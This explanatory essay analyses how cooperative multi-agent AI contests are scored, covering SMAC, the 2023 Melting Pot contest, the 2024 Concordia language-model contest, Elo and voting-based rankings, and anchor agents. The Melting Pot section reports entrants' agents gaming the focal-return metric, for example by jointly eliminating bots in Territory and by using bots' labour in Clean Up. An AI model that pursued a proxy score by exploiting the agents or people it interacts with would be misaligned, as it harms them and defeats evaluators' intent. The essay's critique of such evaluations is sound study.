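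They also showed how much the choice of scenarios could matter. Using the original SMAC data for 14 scenarios, they confirmed that QMIX was better than VDN. They then kept only six scenarios, two from each level of difficulty, a common selection in the literature. QMIX's lead disappeared, and VDN seemed to learn faster.

The protocol that Gorsane and colleagues proposed has these main steps:

1. Train each algorithm 10 times on every task, with the same tuning budget for all. The default length is 2 million steps, or 20 million for algorithms such as MAPPO that learn only from their latest play.
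2. Test the team for 32 episodes after every 10,000 steps.
3. Take the best team found during training and test it for 320 episodes.
4. Rescale the returns on each task so that the lowest and highest among the algorithms become 0 and 1.
5. Report the interquartile mean and the probability of improvement with 95% confidence intervals, and publish the raw data.

Step 3 guards against choosing a checkpoint that scored well by luck. Two million steps allow 200 tests of 32 episodes each. If a team's true win rate were 50% throughout, its best test result would still average about 74%. Retesting that checkpoint on 320 new episodes would give about 50%, with a standard error of 2.8 points.

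The protocol was designed for teams that train together, so its table of results has a row for each training run and a column for each task. Testing with strangers adds the partner as a third dimension. In the study by Yang and colleagues, for example, each training run would have a separate score with each partner in each kitchen. Publishing all those scores would let readers calculate the spread between partners and see whether an entrant's lead over the baseline came from most of the partners or from one or two.

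## What did it show when 8 of 23 teams beat the Melting Pot baseline?

In the final of the 2023 Melting Pot contest, 8 of 23 teams scored above 1.0, meaning that on average their agents earned more than the best baseline in each scenario. Trivedi and colleagues, who ran the contest, count this as progress towards agents that can cooperate with strangers. They also found that high-scoring teams often did well at the strangers' expense.

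### What the teams had to do

More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part. They trained or wrote their agents by any method they liked and submitted a population of agents for each of four environments. If a population had only one agent, copies of it filled all the focal seats. The agents could not send messages but could signal to each other through their actions in the game.

| Environment | Players | Public scenarios | Some of the bots |
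|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 8 | 6 | Always cooperate; always defect; cooperate until another player has defected on them one to three times, then always defect |
| Clean Up | 7 | 9 | Always clean; never clean; take turns; clean only if others do |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | 3 | Plant only red berries; plant only green berries |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | 4 | Attack other players; do nothing |

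In the Prisoner's Dilemma environment, players collect red and green tokens. When two players meet, the tokens they carry decide whether each one cooperates or defects. A player gains by defecting against a cooperator, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators. In Territory, players start in separate rooms and use a beam to claim walls, which then earn them reward. They can also break through walls and remove other players for the rest of the episode.

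The organisers informally defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, with many partners and in many environments. But the ranking used only the focal agents' average return, so the bots' returns did not count.

This makes sense if agents cannot earn a high return without cooperating, as the organisers claimed in *Cooperative AI Contest* (2023), the Cooperative AI Foundation's page announcing the contest. In their later report, Trivedi and colleagues claim only that they chose scenarios in which an agent *could* achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. This weaker claim fits the 22 public scenarios better. In at least five of them, the bots either helped the entrant regardless of what it did or did nothing. For example, an agent that visits a group of unconditional cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns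 the most by defecting against all of them.

### Why 8 of 73 and 8 of 23 are not a rise in success

The contest had three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 (11%) |
| Practice | 12 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 (35%) |
| Final | 51 held-out, including the 12 | 80 | 23 | 8 (35%) |

The share of teams scoring above 1.0 tripled between the development phase and the final, but only because 50 teams left. Eight teams passed in each phase. If they were the same eight, no team rose from below 1.0 to above it. Trivedi and colleagues do not say whether they were.

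Measuring whether success rose would require following the 23 finalists through all three phases. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the scenarios and the number of episodes changed, and the final counted each team's best result from up to three submissions. The 35% figure is also not a good estimate of how often a typical entrant would succeed, since the teams with the weakest results probably had the most reason to drop out.

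The final also reused the 12 practice scenarios, which made up nearly a quarter of it. The practice phase lasted ten days, and AIcrowd allowed two submissions a day, so a team could see up to 20 scores from those scenarios and adjust its agents each time. Separate results for the other 39 scenarios would have better measured how the agents did with bots that had played no part in their development, but Trivedi and colleagues don't give them.

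Tešić and colleagues, who analysed the contest's data in 2025, report that eight weaker entries played only 20 episodes per scenario, fewer than the others. Their data cover 26 entries from 12 teams, and these eight apparently belonged to the four teams that finished just below 1.0. If so, the part of the standard error that comes from chance within episodes would be twice as large for those teams. This probably did not change how many teams beat the baseline, because Trivedi and colleagues found very little overlap between the 95% confidence intervals of the top 12 teams.

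The leaders also scored clearly above 1.0. The 26 entries averaged about 1.20 when every scenario counts equally, even including entries from teams that did not pass. It is hard to say how impressive that is, because the organisers named their baselines (ACB, V-MPO, OPRE, a random agent and exploiters) but did not publish the baselines' returns in the hidden scenarios.

### How did the leaders win?

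Team Marlshmallows came first with four hand-written programs, one for each environment. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how they worked:

- In Territory, each agent began with a fixed sequence of turning and firing its claiming beam. Any neighbour that did not do the same had to be a bot. The agents later broke through walls to take territory that was unclaimed or belonged to bots, and attacked bots when they could reach them.
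- In Clean Up, the agents lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water became cleaners and the others in the line only ate apples. A cleaner also went to eat if it had seen enough other players in the water, two for one cleaner and three for the other.
- In Allelopathic Harvest, the agents ate the nearest ripe berry. If they could see none, they replanted other berries as red. They also fired at any green player that came within range.
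- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents preferred red tokens and took green ones only if they could see no red. Another team's description of the game implies that red stands for defecting.

The sequence in Territory lets focal agents recognize each other. They can usually see only four of the other eight players at the start, so the programmers added a second signal for later meetings. When two focal agents first saw each other, both had to fire the claiming beam. Each agent had only eight others to greet, so any player that fired the beam more than eight times had to be a bot.

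Other teams had similar ideas. Team rookie wanted its agents in Allelopathic Harvest to turn blue, an unpopular colour, so that they could recognise each other. But it mixed up the numbers for red and blue, noticed only on the last day and did badly in that environment. Team monkey_king, which also wrote its rules by hand, had its agents form a line by the river in Clean Up. The agents counted their teammates and divided the work based on the count. With three focal agents, for example, one cleaned and two ate.

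Recognising teammates is useful because an agent can cooperate safely with its own copies and be wary of other agents. But it avoids the problem the contest was supposed to pose, which was how to cooperate with strangers. Agents that share a handshake have agreed on a convention beforehand, and strangers cannot do that.

MeltingTeam, which used reinforcement learning, thought the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with focal agents and defect against bots. The team could not find a way to tell the two apart from the images alone, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone. Its agents probably cooperated with bots more than the team thought ideal.

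Hand-written rules sometimes led to cooperative play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, monkey_king's agents cooperated with everyone and switched to defecting only after repeated defections, with the limit set at five. Marlshmallows' agents mostly defected, even against each other, which lowers their scores when focal agents are in the majority. In a scenario with seven focal agents and one bot, six of the seven players an agent can meet are its own copies.

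This may explain why the winner did so badly there. Trivedi and colleagues estimated that, of eight entries, the winner was the worst at the Prisoner's Dilemma, although it was very good at visiting groups of bots and at defence. The top two teams did extremely well in a few environments and very badly in others. Because scores had no upper limit, very high scores in some environments could make up for low scores in others.

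The success of hand-written programs is also a reason to doubt that the baselines were strong. Apart from the random agent, all the baselines in Agapiou and colleagues' report were trained by reinforcement learning, and none was a hand-written reference agent like the one in the original SMAC experiments. Trivedi and colleagues attribute the winner's success to the games' simplicity, which let programmers watch their agents play and correct mistakes one at a time. They think trained agents might do better in games whose rules are harder to understand.

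### What happened to the bots?

Trivedi and colleagues looked at the bots' returns and at videos of the top 12 teams. Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, and the problem was particularly severe with hand-written agents. Every finalist faced the same 51 scenarios, so these low returns can't be explained by a team having met bots that earn little with anyone.

One video from Territory shows two focal agents and one bot. The focal agents work together to remove the bot, and then share the territory between themselves. An invented example shows why the ranking rewarded this. Suppose the territory is worth 90 points in total, and removing the bot costs nothing:

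| Measure | The three share equally | The two remove the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Average focal return (the contest's measure) | 30 | 45 |
| Bot's return | 30 | 0 |
| Total return | 90 | 90 |
| Lowest return of any player | 30 | 0 |

The contest's score rises by half, although the group gains nothing. If the fight destroyed walls worth 15 points, the two agents would still average 37.5, so their score would rise even though they had made the group worse off.

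The total return does not reveal the problem when removing the bot does not lower it. Trivedi and colleagues define social welfare as the sum of everyone's returns, but they mention alternatives such as the Rawlsian definition, which uses the return of the worst-off player. By that measure, removing the bot lowers welfare from 30 to 0.

Some of the bots in Territory are aggressors, and removing one may be reasonable self-defence, so a low return for a bot does not always mean the team behaved badly. But if a team leaves peaceful bots with much less than other teams do, it is probably taking advantage of them.

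A second example, from Clean Up, is harder to judge. The bots started cleaning if a focal agent cleaned first. The focal agents lined up to recognise each other, cleaned just enough to get the bots started, and then left to eat apples. The bots may then have kept each other going, since each cleans when others do. Trivedi and colleagues do not consider this necessarily antisocial, since the river stays clean and apples keep growing. But the focal agents collect most of the reward while the bots do the work.

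### Did the leaders have cooperative abilities?

Tešić and colleagues tried to find out which abilities explained the scores. The contest's organisers had labelled each of the 51 scenarios with up to 16 demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. If an entry does much worse in scenarios that demand reciprocity than in others, it probably lacks that ability.

The analysis went as follows:

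1. Average each entry's scores over blocks of five episodes. This gives 16 scores per scenario, or 816 in all, for an entry that played 80 episodes.
2. Remove three demands that always occur together with another one, and so cannot be told apart from it.
3. Keep only the demands that go with lower scores, on the grounds that a real demand should make a scenario harder. This leaves seven.
4. Use four-fifths of the data to estimate eight numbers for each entry, namely an ability for each demand and a "base chance" for when a demand is absent.
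5. Predict the remaining fifth and compare the predictions with the actual scores.

The predicted score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a product of seven factors:

predicted score = f₁ × f₂ × … × f₇

Each factor is the entry's ability if the scenario has that demand, and its base chance if not. The factors are multiplied, so a strong ability cannot fully make up for a weak one.

For most entries, the model predicted scores better than the entry's average did. Two standard machine-learning methods, XGBoost and TabPFN, were slightly more accurate, but they do not produce a profile of abilities. For several entries, no method predicted well. Tešić and colleagues therefore compared profiles only for entries where the model explained more than 25% of the variation in scores.

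This is also an easier test than predicting results in new scenarios. Tešić and colleagues say only that they split the rows 80/20. If they split them at random, nearly all the scenarios appeared in both parts, and the model was predicting new episodes in scenarios it already had data on. Leaving out whole scenarios would have better tested whether the abilities carry over.

Their main finding was that high-scoring entries had a higher base chance, while some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with newcomers. They conclude that the leaders plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability. They suspect this of the hand-written winner and several entries that used learning.

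But the estimates are easy to misread. The next table shows what the formula predicts from the published values for three entries, in a scenario with no demands and in scenarios with just one. These entries only illustrate the arithmetic, because the published values include entries that the model predicted poorly.

| | Team 1, entry 3 | Team 4, entry 15 | Team 11, entry 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.837 | 0.811 | 0.743 |
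| Reciprocity ability | 0.416 | 0.820 | 0.668 |
| Visitor ability | 0.974 | 0.508 | 0.599 |
| Predicted score, no demands | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Predicted score, reciprocity only | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Predicted score, visiting only | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Team 1, the contest's winner, has a predicted score of 0.837⁷ = 0.29 in a scenario with no demands and 0.837⁶ × 0.416 = 0.14 in one that demands only reciprocity. Team 11's entry has a much higher reciprocity ability, but its predicted score in the second scenario is 0.11, because its base chance is lower and appears six times in the product. An entry with a higher ability estimate therefore did not necessarily do better when it needed that ability.

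High-scoring entries would be expected to have a high base chance, because base chance affects the prediction in every scenario that lacks at least one of the seven demands, which makes it close to a measure of overall skill. Comparing an entry's predicted scores with and without each demand is a better way to see whether it depended on scenarios without demands. The winner's predicted score falls by half when a scenario demands reciprocity, while Team 11's falls by a tenth and Team 4's does not fall. This supports Tešić and colleagues' conclusion on reciprocity. But the winner's predicted score rises when its agents are visitors, so not every demand lowers it.

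The choice of demands may also have made the entries look less cooperative than they were. Of the 16 demands, three were duplicates and seven stayed in the model, so Tešić and colleagues must have left out the other six because scores were no lower when those demands were present. Some of those six could represent cooperative abilities that the entries had. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that demands with a positive correlation might represent important abilities, but say they had too little data to study them.

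The model also doesn't include each scenario's environment. In the public scenarios, bots that reciprocate appear only in Clean Up and the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the hidden scenarios were similar, the winner's low reciprocity score might come largely from its poor results in the Prisoner's Dilemma, regardless of how the bots there behaved. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest including the environment in future models.

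Trivedi and colleagues had already used a simpler model that included the four environments and four demands. For eight entries, the average squared error was about 0.055 when they predicted from each entry's mean score, 0.026 with their ability model and 0.013 with XGBoost. The three most important features in the XGBoost model were two environments, Clean Up and Territory, and whether the focal agents were visitors. These results are a good reason to take the environment into account, although they do not isolate its effect.

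### What did the organisers conclude?

Trivedi and colleagues argue that the contest produced real progress. Eight teams beat the best baseline in the final, even though it used bots that were not available for training. The successful teams used a range of methods, including reinforcement learning, both alone and combined with imitation learning, so hand-written rules cannot explain all of the gains. The ranking also stayed the same when Trivedi and colleagues used an interquartile mean instead of the ordinary average.

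The stable ranking makes luck a less likely explanation for the results, but the main objection remains. The interquartile mean still counts only the focal agents' returns, so a team that reliably removes a bot keeps its advantage. The contest is therefore good evidence that eight teams could earn more than the baselines among unfamiliar bots, but much weaker evidence that their agents were better at cooperating with those bots.

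One of the three lessons the organisers drew was that hand-written agents were fitted more closely to the contest's measure than learning agents were. The organisers had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and had not allowed for programmers who would. Banning hand-written agents would not be enough, because a programmer can build the same behaviour into a learning agent's reward. Team Tess-v1, for example, trained its agents for Territory with a reward of 1 for removing another player and 0.75 for capturing a wall.

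Another lesson was that ranking teams separately in each environment would have stopped them from winning on the strength of only a few. Here are three invented teams:

| | Scores in the four environments | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team P | 3.0, 1.6, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.30 | 2.0 |
| Team Q | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.5 |
| Team R | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.5 |

P wins on average score, but Q wins on average rank. With ranks, a first place with a score of 3.0 counts the same as any other first place. The organisers suspect that the hidden scenarios were more like the public ones than intended, which would have helped teams that had specialised. They recommend more varied scenarios.

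Their last lesson was to use several measures of social welfare. In the Territory example, reporting the bot's return next to the focal average would have shown the problem immediately. Melting Pot could already record the background population's return, so this would have required no new tests. The organisers would still have had to decide how much weight to give that return. If they had added it to the focal agents' returns, removing the bot would not have lowered a team's score in that example.

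### Have later agents done better?

Trivedi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Melting Pot was still unsolved, with plenty of room for improvement in the vast majority of scenarios. Researchers still use its environments, but often in ways that rule out comparison with the contest's results.

*Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) reports normalised returns for seven methods in three Melting Pot tasks, including Clean Up. In all three, one version of the new method scores 100 and COMA, an older method, scores 0, which suggests that the scale runs from the worst of the seven methods to the best. MAPPO's average of 89.8 would then mean only that its returns were, on average, about 90% of the way from COMA's to the best method's. Even a score of 100 would not be evidence that an agent would have beaten the contest's baseline or its winner.

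Other studies use Melting Pot to answer different questions. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents in five environments and tests them in a sixth, with pre-trained teammates. The contest's agents already knew the environment and only had to deal with new players. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) trains game characters with different personalities and measures whether their behaviour reveals which personality they have. In Clean Up, the method identified the right personality out of ten 69% of the time, but this doesn't measure how well the characters cooperate.

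Researchers could compare newer agents directly with the winning entry and the original baselines by running them all in the contest's 51 final scenarios. Trivedi and colleagues said they would publish all the scenarios, and Marlshmallows' code is already public. But once the scenarios are public, newer agents could have practised with the bots in them, so researchers would also need to test those agents with new bots.

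## Should entrants be scored against a fixed baseline or against each other?

In the Melting Pot contest, the organisers supplied both the partners and the baselines that set the pass mark. Organisers can instead let the entrants play with each other and rank them by the results. The 2024 Concordia contest, which many of the same people ran for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, used both methods. Three of the five leading entrants did well in both settings, and the other two lost most or all of their lead.

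### Five tasks played in words

Concordia is a software library in which language-model agents act by writing down what they want to do. A separate program called the Game Master, also built on a language model, decides what happens next. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) compares the Game Master to the person who runs a tabletop role-playing game. If an agent writes that it is going to a certain pub, the Game Master might reply that the pub is closed.

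Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe the contest's five tasks:

| Task | What the players do | Why cooperating is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a discussion before each choice | A player can promise to cooperate and then defect |
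| Pub Coordination | Choose which pub to visit | Friends want to be together but prefer different pubs, and some pubs close unexpectedly |
| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit | Both merchants gain from a deal, but each wants a better price |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide each day whether to strike or work | A strike can raise everyone's wages, but strikers lose that day's pay |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders | Each elder also has to satisfy the people of their own village |

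Every entrant used the same language model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Contestants wrote only the program around it, which could store memories, do calculations or ask the model a series of questions before acting. The organisers also limited how often an agent could call the model. Teams therefore could not win by paying for a stronger model, and differences between entrants came from their design. But the results describe what agents could do with one small model from 2024, and contestants complained that its actions often didn't match its statements.

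The organisers wrote the test partners themselves and based them on familiar human types, such as naive altruists, stubborn people and people who cooperate only if others do. As in Melting Pot, the entrant's agents were in the majority in some scenarios and in the minority in others. After practising on public scenarios, 25 teams submitted a final agent, and the organisers scored these agents on 14 held-out scenarios.

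In the final round, the leading entrants became each other's partners. Smith and colleagues say in some places that five agents reached this round and in others that six did. Their results tables list the five highest-rated entrants plus the organisers' reference agent, a "rational agent" that had come 16th of 26 in the first round.

### How many entrants beat the rational agent?

Smith and colleagues do not describe how the rational agent makes decisions. Its name suggests that it picks the action it expects to benefit it most, but agents that fit that description could vary widely in skill. But the organisers published the contest's code as version 1.8.9 of Concordia, so other researchers should be able to rerun the same agents.

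The organisers have given two different counts of the entrants that beat their baselines. *Concordia Contest*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2025 summary of the results, gives 15 of the 25 submissions. Smith and colleagues report that only five did significantly better than the rational agent. The two counts are compatible because 15 entrants finished above the rational agent in the first-round ratings, but for at least 10 of them the lead was too small to rule out luck.

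The stricter count, five, comes from a statistical model that adjusts for scenario difficulty and gives a 95% interval for each entrant's difference from the rational agent. If all 25 entrants were really equal to the rational agent, we would expect only about 25 × 0.025 = 0.6 of them to come out significantly better by luck, well below five. However, all 25 comparisons use the same rational agent, so if it had an unlucky set of runs, every entrant would look better than it should.

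The organisers also scored agents on a fixed scale, where 0 is the lowest return theoretically possible in each scenario and 1 is the highest. The average was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. Average scores approached 0.9 in one scenario and exceeded 0.5 in several, but were lower in most. With so much variation, 14 scenarios are too few to estimate the average for new scenarios to within 0.005.

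Several contestants reported that their agents had scored markedly higher in development than on the held-out scenarios. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been too closely fitted to the public scenarios. The held-out scenarios may also have been harder. A fixed reference agent can help separate these explanations, provided that nobody tuned it on the public scenarios. Here is an invented example:

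| | Public scenarios | Held-out scenarios | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Rational agent | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

The drop in the rational agent's score suggests that harder scenarios account for about 0.08 of the entrant's drop. The other 0.07 probably comes from overfitting. Smith and colleagues do not report the rational agent's development scores, so readers cannot make this comparison for the real contest.

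### Elo ratings

The contest's main ranking used Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings of A and B, and E is A's expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives 0.76. After each game, A's rating changes by

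K × (actual score − E)

where K sets the size of the steps. If K is 32 and two players rated 1500 meet, the winner rises to 1516 and the loser drops to 1484. The ratings settle roughly where each player's predicted number of wins matches its actual number.

A designer can score two agents against each other without having them meet, by running each in the same scenario with the same partners and counting the higher score as a win. An agent's rating then depends on which other agents are in the comparison, even though they don't affect its score.

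Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time, and that every agent plays every other agent equally often. Copies of the same agent beat each other half the time. These are the ratings that match the results, with the average set to 1500:

| Pool | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 |
| A, B and three copies of C | 1428 | 1572 | 1500 |
| Three copies of A, B and C | 1500 | 1428 | 1572 |

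Adding two copies of C doesn't change any agent or the result of any pairing, but it raises B's rating, because B beats C, and lowers A's, because A loses to C. The formula now predicts that B will beat A 70% of the time, although A actually beats B 75% of the time.

Something similar can happen in a real contest even if nobody submits exact copies. Concordia contestants watched the public leaderboard, tried to guess the leaders' strategies from the names of their agents, and adjusted their own agents. Some teams disguised their agents' names to prevent this. If many teams imitate the same leader, agents that do well against that strategy gain rating points.

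Elo also has no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every rating changes none of the predictions, so someone has to choose what the average will be. In the Concordia contest, the 26 first-round ratings average 1500, and so do the six in the final, so a rating of 1500 means average among the entrants in that round. If every entrant in next year's contest were twice as good, the average could still be 1500.

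### Ranking agents by votes

The organisers recalculated the rankings with methods from voting theory. Each task counts as a ballot that ranks the agents by their scores, and the methods combine the ballots in different ways.

**Copeland's method** gives an agent one point for every other agent it beats in a majority of the votes, and half a point for each tie.

**Ranked Pairs** accepts these majority wins in order from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that contradict the ones already accepted.

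**Maximal lotteries** assign each agent a probability such that no agent would win more often than it lost against an agent drawn from the lottery. In the iterative version used in the contest, the agents with positive probabilities take the top places, and the method then repeats with the rest.

These methods can disagree completely when the pairwise results form a cycle. Suppose nine scenarios each count as a vote on A, B and C. The order is ABC in four scenarios, BCA in two and CAB in three. A then beats B by 7 votes to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

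| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Elo | A first, B and C level |
| Copeland | All three tie with one point each |
| Ranked Pairs | A, B, C |
| Maximal lottery | A 33%, B 11%, C 56% |

Ranked Pairs accepts A's win over B and B's win over C, then skips C's narrow win over A because it would complete a cycle. The maximal lottery gives C the highest probability because only B beats C, and B has a low probability after its heavy loss to A.

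The methods also respond differently to copies. If two copies of C are added, B takes the lead under Copeland with three points, because it beats C and both copies. Ranked Pairs still puts A first and B second. In the maximal lottery, C and its copies share C's original 56%, and A and B keep their old probabilities. A designer who worries about teams imitating each other therefore has a reason to use Ranked Pairs or maximal lotteries.

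### Did the choice of method matter in the contest?

The organisers also tried an experimental method that applies maximal lotteries to individual runs instead of averaging the runs for each task first. Here are the published first-round ranks of the five finalists, the rational agent and one agent that narrowly missed the final:

| Agent | Elo | Copeland | Maximal lotteries | Individual runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
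| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| super_agent | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| xaurish_v2v_agent | 7 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Rational agent | 16 | 14 | 15 | 17 |

The methods rank all 26 agents in similar orders. The rank correlation with Elo, where 1 means the same order, is about 0.98 for Copeland, 0.96 for maximal lotteries and 0.87 for individual runs.

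Small differences still mattered because only five entrants could advance. Under Copeland or maximal lotteries, xaurish_v2v_agent would have reached the final. If the organisers had ranked agents by individual runs, taehun_cgcal, which went on to win the contest, would have missed the final. Smith and colleagues write that the same three agents led under every method, but in their tables only MegaMind is always in the top three.

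The first-round table for Ranked Pairs is probably mislabelled, so this comparison leaves it out. The table shows MegaMind sharing first place with super_agent. But MegaMind had a Copeland score of 25, meaning it beat each of the other 25 agents by a majority, and Ranked Pairs always puts such an agent first on its own. The table's 26 scores also add up to 325, the number of pairs among 26 agents. Copeland scores always add up to that total, but Ranked Pairs scores don't have to. The organisers may have printed a second set of Copeland scores, calculated from the data in some other way.

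In the final, Elo and all three voting methods ranked taehun_cgcal first, fluffyagent second and the loss-aversion agent third. But Elo ranked MegaMind last, behind the rational agent, while the voting methods ranked MegaMind fourth and the rational agent last.

Elo ratings depend on how often an agent wins, while Copeland scores depend only on whether it wins more often than it loses against each opponent. Suppose MegaMind won 52% of its comparisons with each of the other two low-placed agents and 30% with each of the top three, for an average of 39%. Suppose the rational agent won 48% against the other two low-placed agents and 40% against the top three, for an average of 43%. MegaMind would have the lower Elo rating even though it won most of its comparisons with the rational agent.

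### What happened when the partners changed?

Because the rational agent played in both rounds, its rating can serve as a common reference point. Subtracting it from each finalist's rating gives that finalist's lead in Elo points:

| Agent | Lead in the first round | Lead in the final |
|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 87 | 102 |
| fluffyagent | 100 | 79 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 85 | 74 |
| super_agent | 89 | 17 |
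| MegaMind | 111 | −26 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 102 points means beating the rational agent about 64% of the time. The five finalists were within 26 points of each other in the first round, when they played with designer-written partners. Their scores spread out much more when they played with each other. Three agents roughly kept their lead over the rational agent, super_agent lost most of its lead, and MegaMind fell behind.

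MegaMind's developers built it to choose among several "expert" personalities according to how the other players had behaved. Perhaps those personalities suited the organisers' partners better than they suited other entrants. The winner tried to find common ground with the other agents while still weighing its own expected profit, an approach that may depend less on who the partners are. But the published ratings have no error bars, and the final included only six agents, so luck may explain some of the changes.

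### The case for each kind of comparison

The main advantage of a fixed reference is that it makes results from different years comparable. If one entrant beats the rational agent by 0.05 and another beats it by 0.15 two years later, on the same scenarios with the same partners, the second result is better. Scores on the theoretical range are also comparable across years.

The disadvantage of a fixed baseline is that contestants can prepare for it. Of the 20 Concordia teams that answered a survey, 16 said they had tested their ideas against baseline agents. That is a sensible way to develop an agent, but over several years, teams would learn the weaknesses of any baseline that stayed the same. Agents may also become too strong for the baseline to test them well, as happened with many of the armies in SMAC. Beating an agent that runs on Gemma 2 would be a very low standard for the language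 models of 2026.

When entrants are scored against each other, the test gets harder as they improve, and nobody can practise with rivals that are still secret. The test also includes behaviour that the organisers did not think of. But the ratings have no fixed reference point, so they are not enough on their own to tell whether the field as a whole has improved or declined.

Cooperation may decline even if the models become more capable. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports experiments in which recent models consistently defected in social dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reasoned at length first. If a pool gradually fills with such agents, its average Elo rating stays at 1500. Agents that expect the worst of their partners may rise in the ranking, even though they would miss opportunities with more cooperative partners.

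### Keeping dated anchor agents in every pool

Organisers can combine the two approaches by putting the same few agents, called anchors, into every year's pool. The anchors play like any other entrant but cannot win a prize. Since the anchors stay the same, any change in their ratings comes from differences in the pool or from luck.

Suppose three anchors from 2024 enter a new pool in 2026, and both pools have an average rating of 1500:

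| Anchor | 2024 rating | 2026 rating | 2026 rating + 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1450 | 1330 | 1450 |
| 2 | 1500 | 1390 | 1510 |
| 3 | 1550 | 1420 | 1540 |
| Average | 1500 | 1380 | 1500 |

The anchors' average has fallen by 120 points because the pool is stronger. Adding 120 to each 2026 rating puts it on the 2024 scale, so a new entrant rated 1540 in the 2026 pool becomes 1660.

The last column also shows whether a single shift describes the change well. Here it does, because each anchor's corrected rating is within 10 points of its old one. If one anchor had risen by 100 points and another had fallen by 100, the new pool would differ in style as well as strength, and no single shift could put the two years on one scale. The organisers could not detect this with only one anchor, so they should choose several that differ in both skill and behaviour.

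An anchor also has to stay the same agent. If it depends on a language model, the organisers need to keep its program, its settings and the exact version of the model. They can store a model with public weights, such as Gemma 2, but a company may withdraw a model it offers only as an online service.

In Concordia, the organisers must also preserve the Game Master, because its language models decide what happens and assign the scores. A new Game Master could change every agent's score, including the anchors'. The library has also changed since the contest. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind releases Concordia library v2.0* reports that version 2.0 replaced the "factories" of earlier versions with "prefabs", ready-made sets of components. Researchers would therefore have to adapt the old agents or run them with version 1.8.9.

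Organisers who move every entrant to a newer model can run the rational agent with both the old model and the new one. Suppose it scores 0.40 with Gemma 2 and 0.55 with the new model, while the best entrant scores 0.60. Of the entrant's 0.20 gain over the old version, 0.15 comes from giving the same program a better model and 0.05 from the entrant's design. Organisers can then use the old version to compare results across years, and the new version as a reference that contestants can't beat simply because their model is newer.

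There does not seem to have been another Concordia contest, or a published rerun of the 2024 scenarios with models from 2025 or 2026. Later contests for language-model agents have relied more on changing pools of opponents. *MindGames* (2026) describes a contest at NeurIPS 2025 in which 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games. The contest based its ratings on TrueSkill, which also estimates how uncertain each rating is.

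In the GLEE Competition of August 2026, agents bargained, negotiated and tried to persuade each other in a pool that also included human players. The organisers listed their benchmark models and any baselines on the leaderboard by rating, but left them unranked and ineligible for prizes. These agents can serve as anchors for the next contest if the organisers enter them again unchanged.
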